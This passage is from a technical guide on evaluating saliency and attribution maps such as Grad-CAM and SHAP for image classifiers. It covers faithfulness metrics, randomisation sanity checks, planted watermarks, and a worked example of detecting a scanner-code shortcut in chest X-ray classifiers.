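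A metric can also show which of two maps better predicts the effect of a specific intervention. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much the score for "cecum" would fall if the green inset in its endoscopy pictures were blacked out. With a black baseline, the sum of the SHAP attributions inside the inset predicts the fall. Grad-CAM's values first need a conversion factor fitted on other pictures. The map whose predictions are closer to the actual fall on average is better for this purpose. For a single picture, the map is unnecessary because blacking out the inset gives the answer directly.

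The third use is to check whether a sampling budget is large enough. Take the infidelity test from the previous section, with the image (2, 4) and three equally likely changes: blacking out the left pixel, the right pixel or both. For GradientSHAP with a black baseline and n draws, the average infidelity is

(8 + 14/n) / 3

The average infidelity is 3.6 with 5 draws and 2.69 with 200. More draws cannot bring it below 2.67, the infidelity of the exact values (3, −2), so 5 draws are too few and 200 are nearly as good as any larger number.

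The average matters here because a single run can be misleading. If two of the 5 draws fall on the second half of the line, the map is (2.4, −1.6) and its infidelity is 2.59. This is better than the exact map's infidelity, even though the map is a less accurate estimate of what GradientSHAP is supposed to compute. Running the method several times with different random seeds guards against this.

### Questions that a metric leaves open

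A removal metric cannot show which baseline is right, because it needs a value to replace the removed pixels, and choosing that value raises the same question as choosing a baseline. In the two-pixel network, each SHAP map did best when the replacement value matched its baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the training set's average colour, which avoids matching the black baseline that some of the methods use. This is fairer to methods without a black baseline, but it could favour a map whose baseline is the average colour.

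Studies disagree about how severe the problem is. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tried black, blurred, noisy and other replacements and found the same trends with all of them, while *Back to the Baseline* found considerable changes in the ranking. These results may be compatible, because changing the replacement value can change the order of methods with similar scores without closing a large gap between two others.

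Metrics also can't determine which question matters. Elisha and colleagues point out that most of them test "why husky?", when a user may want to know "why husky and not shih-tzu?" In ordinary deletion, a map scores well if removing the pixels it highlights lowers the husky probability, even if those pixels show features that all dogs share. For the comparison with a shih-tzu, they remove the highlighted pixels in steps and track the shih-tzu probability minus the husky probability. The faster this difference rises, the better the map scores. Both tests are reasonable, but a map can do well on one and badly on the other.

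Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending, where American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the joint effect, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed reason. The notice is right if the law's purpose is to identify the largest shares of responsibility, but it is a poor guide if the purpose is to help applicants find the most useful correction, and the model's scores are the same under both purposes.

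Faithfulness metrics also can't show whether a network relies on sound evidence. If a network recognised the cecum only by the inset, a map that highlighted only the inset would rightly score very well on deletion and insertion. Deciding whether a diagnosis should depend on the inset requires medical judgement.

### Reporting uncertainty over images and settings

Published scores often come with a ± figure, which is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the average. In the workshop benchmark, Grad-CAM's insertion area on ImageNet is 0.630 ± 0.19, where 0.19 is the spread across individual images. With 5,000 images, the standard error of the average is 0.19/√5,000, or about 0.003. Integrated gradients scored 0.320 with a similar standard error, so the choice of images can't explain the gap. The deletion metric reverses the order of the two methods on the same dataset, so here the choice of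 metric matters far more than the sample of images.

Small gaps between scores need more care, because a ranking gives them the same weight as large ones. On infidelity, Grad-CAM ranks above integrated gradients with a score of 0.081 against 0.083, although each score has a standard error of about 0.002. In the ranking, this win counts as much as the gap of 0.31 on insertion.

The best way to compare two methods is to subtract their faithfulness scores image by image, because some images are hard for every method. A paper can then report the average difference, its 95% interval (about two standard errors either way) and the share of images on which each method scored better. The share is useful to a doctor looking at a single scan, since a method can be better on average and still score worse on 40% of images. When several images come from one patient, the calculation should use the patient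 as the unit, or the interval will be too narrow.

Each setting needs its own row in the results. *Learn to Rank* averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, which is better than relying on one but can hide a reversal in the ranking. In the two-pixel network, the deletion area averaged over black and bright replacements is 3.875 for SHAP and 2.625 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM scores better overall. But SHAP did far better with black pixels, so someone who only cares about black replacements would choose the wrong map if they relied on the average.

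Other recent papers report their settings more openly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and runs the test with two kinds of replacement because earlier work had found the result sensitive to such choices. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests class activation maps, arguing that single pixels do not match the maps' granularity, and states each metric's bias where it is relevant. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several metrics and any conflicts between their results. A comparison of Grad-CAM with SHAP therefore needs at least two replacement values, including one other than the SHAP baseline, and two patch sizes, each with its own random control.

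## Tests in which the right answer is known

A removal metric scores a map without a correct map to compare it with. In some tests, researchers know part of the answer in advance. For example, if they replace a network's trained weights with random numbers, the network no longer recognises anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained networks one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

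Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The maps from the two failed methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients, the closest relative of GradientSHAP in the study, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of an ImageNet classifier were randomised. The absolute values also kept much of their ranking, but when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

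Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark, its maps for the same classifier stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### What SHAP maps keep from the image

Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP all multiply by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which does not depend on the network. For a linear network with random weights w1 and w2, a two-pixel image with values (2, 4) and a black baseline, the attributions are 2 × w1 and 4 × w2. If both weights are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each attribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the second pixel's attribution has the larger absolute value about 70% of the time because that pixel is brighter.

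Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replying to an earlier version of the randomisation study, attributed the apparent failure of integrated gradients on handwritten digits to pixels that score zero whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and with a black baseline the method gives them exactly zero for any network. Two unrelated maps of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in just half their pixels.

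When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomized. Multiplying a digit by two different sets of random numbers gives two images with almost the same correlation, 0.42. When the signs were kept, the correlation was zero. As they point out, this shows only that the test had not proved integrated gradients untrustworthy, not that the method can be trusted.

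Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, left out the multiplication. For integrated gradients, this roughly halved the structural similarity between the maps of the trained and randomised networks. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP maps without the multiplication also changed clearly when the weights did. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at a map both with and without it, although a map without it shows effects per unit of brightness and no longer divides up the score.

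Methods that score superpixels have a similar problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) completely randomised VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and found that LIME and Kernel SHAP maps then ranked the pixels quite differently, but the directions of their edges still correlated at about 0.86 with those in the original maps. The superpixels come from the image, so randomising the network doesn't move their borders.

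### Objections to the randomisation tests

In wiring A, Grad-CAM's only channel is (2, 4), so its map is either a multiple of (2, 4) or blank. Randomising the outer weights therefore either leaves the rescaled map unchanged or makes it blank. Larger networks have many channels for the random weights to mix, but the feature maps don't change until the randomisation reaches the layers that produce them.

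Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that an accurate map should therefore keep some of its structure. They prove that strongly active channels will probably dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores often stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

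Binder and colleagues also show that measuring structural similarity in the randomisation test favours noisy maps. A map of independent random numbers gets close to the best possible score, because it has little similarity to any other map, even another random one. This helps the gradient methods that produce speckled maps. In a test that replaced highlighted regions with blurred ones, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

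The choice of task also matters. If a picture contains only a digit, trained and random networks may both produce maps of the digit, so the similarity is weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on these pairs, but highlighted both halves of the picture for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed earlier but passed on these tasks, although the evidence is example maps rather than scores.

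Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to remove speckle, and randomises from the bottom layer up. Their efficient version compares only the trained and the fully random network:

result = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, and it is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. A faithful map's entropy should rise once the network is randomized, so a higher result is better.

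All ten methods tested, including Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP, responded to the model's weights. Their rankings changed a lot between the original and efficient tests, and no method was consistently best. In some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. The revised tests gained little in reliability. For five methods on ResNet-18, the original test scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smooth version 0.65 and the efficient version 0.63.

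*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the top-down test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images. Randomising only the final classifier lowered the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Randomising the whole network lowered them to 0.18 and 0.26. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. That may be too harsh, since most of the network was still intact when SmoothGrad scored 0.75, but it is a fair warning against assuming that the classifier learned the fine structure in a map. Even a pass would have been limited evidence, as Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

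### Cutting pixels off

The surest way to know that a pixel doesn't matter is to disconnect it. Removing the right pixel from wiring A leaves f = ReLU(3·ReLU(x1) − 1), which gives the image (2, 4) a score of 5. With a black baseline, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both give (5, 0). HiResCAM gives (6, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and 0 and weights both pixels by the result, 1.5. This gives (3, 6), so the disconnected pixel gets the higher value.

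The VGG-like network described earlier, with its bottom rows cut off, revealed the same fault on photographs. The idea extends to a grid of several pictures in which the class score receives signals from only one cell, so any heat in the other cells is an error. But this test can't show whether a method divides the score sensibly within the connected cell, and it favours methods that follow every connection back to the pixels.

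### Planted watermarks and suppressors

Planting a watermark in the pictures leaves the network intact, but someone has to check that the network uses the watermark. *Feature salience* describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats did. The third set had no watermarks.

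Networks trained on the confounded set had an AUROC (the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat) of 0.92 on test pictures with the same confound. Their AUROC dropped to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both kinds of test pictures, so only the confounded networks were using the watermark as a sign of a dog.

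The maps barely reflected whether the network had learned from the confounded or the balanced set. The paper tested GradientSHAP, integrated gradients and three other methods, but not Grad-CAM. On watermarked pictures, the watermark's area got about twice the average heat with either training set. For GradientSHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 63% of the variation in that heat, while the choice of training set explained 2%.

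This is the paper's evidence that maps mostly follow what stands out in a picture, but this heat should not all be called an error. Networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their scores. The paper also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against "dog".

Another of its results is harder to defend. The paper repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that bright pixels had low numbers. The networks were about as accurate as before, but GradientSHAP now gave the watermark's area less heat when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Multiplying by the distance from a baseline near zero would have this effect.

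The balanced set raises a further difficulty, because the watermark there may be a suppressor variable. A suppressor carries no information about the class by itself, but helps the network remove a disturbance from a feature that does. Suppose haze adds brightness h to the left pixel of the two-pixel network and 3h to the right, while an object adds s to the left pixel only. The score is

ReLU(3(s + h) − 3h − 1) = ReLU(3s − 1)

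so it depends only on the object. The image (2, 4) has s = 2/3 and h = 4/3. The haze has nothing to do with the class, but the network needs the right pixel to subtract it, and SHAP with a black baseline gives that pixel −2.

*Feature salience* argues that an important feature should be statistically associated with the class, so by that standard this would be a fault. The −2 is a reasonable description of the network, because blacking out the right pixel raises the score from 1 to 5. It is misleading only if someone reads it as evidence that haze differs between the classes.

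### Varying how much the network relies on the cue

A single planted cue shows whether a map highlights it, but not whether the highlighting gets stronger as the network relies more on the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied the share of training images with a watermark that distinguished zebras from horses. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that works backwards through the network, and ranked the watermark among 12 image segments.

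When a quarter of the pictures carried the watermark, its average rank was about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. When the network relied only on the watermark, the rank was 1.5 and accuracy changed by 50%. The ranking detected the watermark even when its effect was small, but was a poor guide to how much it could harm accuracy.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a solid block of colour, with a different colour for each class, and trains a separate classifier for each block rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The more a classifier relies on the block, the smaller the attributions of the real content should be. Testing for this decrease is more demanding than checking whether the attribution map highlights the block.

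### Synthetic objects and logical functions

Synthetic pictures let researchers control everything in the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, to test the coarse grids of CAM methods. The background carries no information about the class, so the paper takes the shape itself as the correct map. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong, since a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

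Objects with removable parts avoid this problem. In FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, the same bird can be drawn again without its beak or wings, so no grey or black patch is needed to hide the part. The change in the classifier's score measures how important that part is.

The most thorough of these tests use logical functions. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, use datasets built from logical gates, containing every possible combination of inputs, so they can work out which inputs determine the class. There can be several right answers. If the rule is "x1 or x2" and both are on, either one is enough, so a map can correctly highlight one or both. They therefore work out the smallest and largest sets of relevant inputs, and use the scores of inputs that never matter as a reference level, because an irrelevant input should not score higher than one that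 the answer requires.

None of the methods analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero. This is partly because one number per input can't show that either input alone would be enough. For example, when x1 and x2 are both on, Shapley values with an all-off baseline give each input 1/2 whether the rule is "x1 or x2" or "x1 and x2".

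### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

The researchers in all these tests knew where to look, but someone auditing a classifier usually doesn't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work that revealed unwanted strategies by grouping similar attribution maps, without anyone naming the strategies beforehand. This is evidence that maps can lead people to a cue they didn't suspect, at least when software first sorts the maps into recurring patterns.

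It is weaker evidence that a person looking through heatmaps would notice the cue or correctly dismiss a harmless one. The zebra experiment doesn't test this either, because the watermark was one of the 12 segments chosen for ranking. If heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not the network relies on it, as in *Feature salience*, people will raise false alarms. The green inset in the endoscopy pictures may be a false alarm, because ResNet50's maps put extra heat on it but blacking it out hardly changed the accuracy.

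*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* also criticises most such work for examining images one at a time, without a statistical test over the dataset. Its method divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings across networks. This works better for a cue that stays in one place, such as the inset, than for one that moves around.

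### From a planted cue to an ordinary classifier

Most planted cues, such as a coloured block, are visible, compact and strong enough to decide the class almost alone. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence may be spread over fur, outline and background, which carry partly overlapping information. A method that finds the block can still divide the score badly among these features, so finding it shows only that the method can work when the evidence is easy to separate.

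Failing such a test is somewhat better evidence of how a method behaves on ordinary pictures than passing one, because a method that highlights a disconnected region has made a mistake that would still occur in ordinary pictures but go unnoticed. But the cause of the failure matters too. Grad-CAM fails on the disconnected network because it averages unequal gradients, so this failure isn't evidence against using it at the last layer of a normal ResNet-50, where averaging loses nothing.

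Test results should carry over best when the planted cue resembles the suspected one in size, brightness and position, and when the test network has the same design as the network being explained and similar training data. For example, a test for faint scanner marks should use faint planted marks. If GradientSHAP with a black baseline highlights a bright block, that is poor evidence that it would highlight a dark block.

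### Comparing maps with human outlines

Outlines drawn by people seem to offer a known answer for ordinary pictures. The pointing game measures how often the hottest pixel lies inside the outline, which was 86.8% of the time for Grad-CAM on polyps. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total heat inside the outline. If the outline contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K hottest pixels that fall inside it.

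These measures score localisation, which is how well a map agrees with a region that someone has marked. They don't test whether the map is faithful to the network. If an annotator outlines the left pixel in the two-pixel network, the SHAP map (3, −2) scores a hit in the pointing game and Grad-CAM's map (2, 4) from wiring A scores a miss. If the annotator outlines the right pixel instead, the results swap, although the network and both maps are unchanged.

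Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks on three datasets. These are the relevance rank accuracies for a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet. A random map would score about the same as the outline's share of the picture:

| Pictures | Outline's share of picture | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | Classifier's AUROC |
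|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.458 | 0.356 | 1.00 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.266 | 0.198 | 1.00 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM does better on the first two, but on collapsed lungs both methods score close to chance. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the outlines, or that the outlines are so small that slight misplacement ruins the score. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

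An older study of chest X-rays raised similar doubts. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten conditions. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, every method located disease less well than the radiologists did. The researchers suspected this was because the maps were coarse, since software stretched them from 14 by 14 cells to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. The result is a good reason not to use such maps to outline disease, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent the network, which may have relied on different parts of the image than a radiologist would.

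Training can also improve localisation directly. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026) trained ResNet-50s to recognise three kinds of brain tumour. For half of the networks, they added a training goal that the Grad-CAM map should flip or crop with the scan. Training never used the tumour outlines.

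| Average over five test groups | Ordinary training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel inside tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (high is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (high is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, but the removal metrics gave conflicting results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the spread between test groups, so they are weak evidence that faithfulness changed. Training with the extra goal also produced different networks, which may rely on different parts of the scan.

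For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were over 94% accurate, but the most strongly highlighted pixel lay inside the tumour on fewer than 13% of scans. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. A map that highlights regions outside the tumour may therefore correctly show what the network used.

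## How to choose a method for a given question

The choice of method depends on the question, and someone who suspects a problem with a classifier may have several. Suppose a hospital uses a ResNet-50 to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One scanner, used in the emergency department, where pneumonia is common, prints a small white code in the top left corner of every image. The network may therefore have learned to predict pneumonia from the code instead of the lungs.

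This hospital is fictional, but real classifiers have the same problem. The maps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the datasets with and without COVID-19. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how a classifier that relies on a hospital code in the corner of the image does well where it was trained, then fails without warning at a clinic whose scanner doesn't print one.

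The hospital can choose and test a method in seven steps:

1. State the question.
2. Fix the class score and the granularity.
3. Choose baselines that express the comparison.
4. Rule out methods that the architecture or the budget excludes.
5. Check convergence.
6. Test the method on a planted cue.
7. Confirm the finding by editing the image.

### Matching questions to methods

| Question | Method | Reason |
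|---|---|---|
| Roughly where is the evidence for pneumonia? | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | It is fast, needs no baseline, and loses nothing by averaging at this layer of a ResNet-50 |
| How much does each region raise or lower the score, compared with other X-rays? | GradientSHAP or DeepSHAP | The values have signs and add up to a stated difference |
| Does the code matter? | Edit the code and run the network again | This measures the effect directly |
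| Is this prediction wrong? | The network's confidence | Maps add almost nothing |

The last row is based on a large test by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and at sites in California and Vietnam. For each finding, they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011.

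On the Vietnamese X-rays, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half whose maps focused most on the chest lowered it only to 50%. A confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest, so its map looks as sensible as the map for a correct finding. Chapagai and colleagues summarized each map only by its focus on the chest, and another measure might do better.

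GradientSHAP is preferable to DeepSHAP when the network contains layers that the DeepSHAP software has no rule for, such as layer normalisation. It is also better for comparing two versions of a network that compute the same function, because its values don't depend on how the network implements that function.

DeepSHAP is preferable for an ordinary ReLU network when the background set is small and there are many images to explain. It makes no random draws, so it gives the same map every time. With ten baselines, it takes about as much work as 20 ordinary gradients, compared with 200 for the SHAP library's default GradientSHAP. With 100 baselines, the two methods take about the same amount of work.

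### The scanner code, step by step

The hospital asks whether the code raises the pneumonia score and, if so, whether the increase is large enough to change a result. "Does the network look at the right things?" is too vague to test.

**Class score.** X-ray classifiers often compute a separate logit for each disease and convert each logit to a probability independently. The class score here is the pneumonia logit. If an X-ray's logit is 0.8 above the threshold for a positive result, the result depends on the code only if removing the code lowers the logit by more than 0.8.

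Suppose the code covers 20 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about a fifth of the area of one cell in ResNet-50's last grid. Grad-CAM can highlight the corner but can't separate the code from a shoulder beside it. Finer maps can help. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps also highlighted wires, tubes and annotations. The hospital therefore makes a pixel map and adds up the attributions inside the code's rectangle.

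**Baselines.** The hospital needs background X-rays from its other scanners, with the same share of pneumonia cases so that the comparison isn't mostly between sick and healthy patients. A background set of 50 X-rays from the same scanner would hide the code, because they all have the same code in the same place, so its pixels would match every baseline and get zero attribution.

Sarpong and Commey warn that a baseline of zeros is almost always wrong for images. White letters on a black border are a reasonable exception, because a truly black baseline shows what the corner would look like without the letters. A black baseline is still a poor choice for dark lungs.

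The baseline can also be the same X-ray with the code painted over. Every pixel outside the code then gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions inside it add up to the change in score. Running the network on both images gives the same total without any attribution method, so SHAP is more useful here for comparing the code with other regions.

Kernel SHAP is impractical for 50,000 pixels, but exact Shapley values are feasible for a few regions. With five regions (the code, each lung, the heart and everything else), there are 2⁵ = 32 sets of regions, so 50 baselines take 1,600 runs. However, the network has to score images that combine one patient's lungs with another's heart. The hospital uses GradientSHAP for the pixel map and the exact values as a check. If the two methods give the code very different totals after enough draws, the code and the rest of the image have strong joint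 effects.

**Convergence.** Chapagai and colleagues used 50 background X-rays and 100 draws. If each draw picks a background at random, each background has a 13% chance of never being picked, so six or seven of the 50 typically go unused. Summing values over the whole chest averages out some of the resulting error, but less of it averages out over a code of only 200 pixels. The hospital increases the number of draws until the code's total varies between random seeds by much less than 0.8, the amount that would change the result.

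**A planted cue.** The hospital should also test whether GradientSHAP can distinguish a cue that this network uses from one that it ignores. To do this, the hospital can adapt the watermark experiment in *Feature salience* by fine-tuning two copies of the network on X-rays with a new mark in another corner. The mark appears mostly on pneumonia cases in the first copy's training data, and equally often on cases with and without pneumonia in the second's. The hospital then edits the mark to confirm that only the first copy relies on it. If the mark gets similar attributions in both copies, as the watermark did, the hospital can't use the map to tell whether the network uses the scanner code.

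*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simpler test. A network trained with a marker in one corner was 98% accurate on pictures with the marker and 63% accurate on pictures without it. Grad-CAM's hottest point lay in that corner on all the marked pictures, but also on 92% of the clean ones. For a network that had never seen the marker, the hottest point was rarely in that corner. Grad-CAM separated the two networks well, but heat in the corner didn't mean that a marker was present.

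A map can also fail to show that a missing cue caused an error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the cause because the patch wasn't in the picture. If the hospital's network misses pneumonia on X-rays from other scanners, the maps for those X-rays may not show that it was relying on the code.

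The hospital edits the X-rays directly, painting over the code on those from the suspect scanner and pasting it into those from the others. It needs both tests because removing the code may not change the network's output when pneumonia is clearly visible, while adding it could still push a healthy patient's score over the threshold. As controls, the hospital paints over a patch of equal size in another corner and pastes in a meaningless code of the same size.

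If the real code raises the logit by 1.2 on average and the meaningless one raises it by 0.1, the network relies on the real code. The hospital can then count how many results change to see how much this matters in practice. If neither code has an effect, the hospital can rule out the code, but the network may still rely on traces the scanner leaves in the noise or brightness of the image.

For cues that are harder to paint over, the hospital can split its test images by whether the cue is present and compare the classifier's performance on the two groups. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier of collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. This check needs no map, but patients with drains may also differ in other ways that affect the result.

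Another option is to edit images with an image generator. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used one to add diseases to real X-rays and found that adding one disease changed four classifiers' predictions for others. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. However, for most of the other diseases, 35% to 50% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, so part of the rise in enlarged-heart predictions was correct. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may include changes people can't see.

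### Four common shortcuts

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved that method. Their most common reasons were that one method was inherently better, for example because of its theory or publication date (33%), and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%).

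Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule or favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a metric. The paper's figure of 86% is the 12 of these 14 people who relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do.

No method suits every question. For example, someone who only uses Grad-CAM would never learn from its maps that the right pixel in wiring A lowers the score. Someone who always uses the same method does learn its settings and weaknesses, and can't pick whichever map supports their view. Choosing a method for each question before looking at any maps keeps most of these benefits.

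**A map that looks right may not show what the network used.** An absurd map can expose a mistake, such as explaining the wrong class. But *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that people may reject a map because it correctly shows a shortcut they didn't expect. In the hospital's case, a map that highlights the lungs would look right even if the network were reading the code.

Averaging maps from several methods should cancel some of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Somani and Prasad found that a plain average can be blurry, so they gave more weight to concentrated maps that overlapped with the others. On PASCAL VOC, the combined map's overlap with object outlines, which measures localisation rather than faithfulness, was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the best single method. On underwater photographs, it was 0.55, well below Grad-CAM++ at 0.74.

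An average also has no clear meaning when the maps measure different things. For wiring A, rescaling Grad-CAM's (2, 4) and SHAP's (3, −2) to the range 0 to 1 gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which hides the disagreement. Adding Score-CAM, which agrees with Grad-CAM, changes the average to about (0.33, 0.67), so two methods with the same flaw outweigh the one that has the signs right.

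Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each method highlights the wrong region on 20% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of images. If their errors come from a shared assumption, such as one weight per channel, both are wrong on the same 20%, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one method provides.

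Schwarzschild and colleagues train networks so that different explanation methods agree more, and argue that the choice between methods matters less when their explanations agree. To check that this training didn't make the explanations meaningless, they added random features to one dataset. LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time for ordinary networks and 9.1% of the time for networks trained for agreement.

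Training a network so that the explanation methods agree may suit someone building a new model, but their agreement is then weaker evidence. A network can also rely entirely on a scanner code in the image, with every method agreeing that it does.

### What people can do with the maps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 people maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. The participants estimated how accurate a ResNet50 was on each of 12 classes and predicted which pictures it would classify correctly.

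| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (high is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, but the differences were small, and its lead over guided backpropagation on single pictures could be due to chance. No group worked without maps, so the study doesn't show that any of the maps helped. A ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of ImageNet pictures, so someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would be wrong on only about 24% of typical pictures.

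The metrics were poor predictors of these results. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, although Grad-CAM helped people more. For LIME maps, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates. These associations are uncertain because each is based on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes.

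Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups, so asking people whether they like a map cannot replace testing what they can do with it. Another study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object a heatmap pointed to, which tests whether people can read a map, not whether it helps them predict the network's mistakes.

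Kraft and colleagues tested eight sleep specialists on their real task, marking arousals in overnight recordings, with help from a network. When the specialists used the network to check their finished work, seeing explanations as well as its suggestions improved their median performance by about 30%. The explanations included confidence scores and the decision threshold as well as DeepLIFT attributions, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement.

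### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions, which they present as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. They show that the answers can be short. In their example of integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, the baseline is a blurred image and the number of steps is 200, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. They don't state whether the map keeps its signs, although the second item on their checklist includes this.

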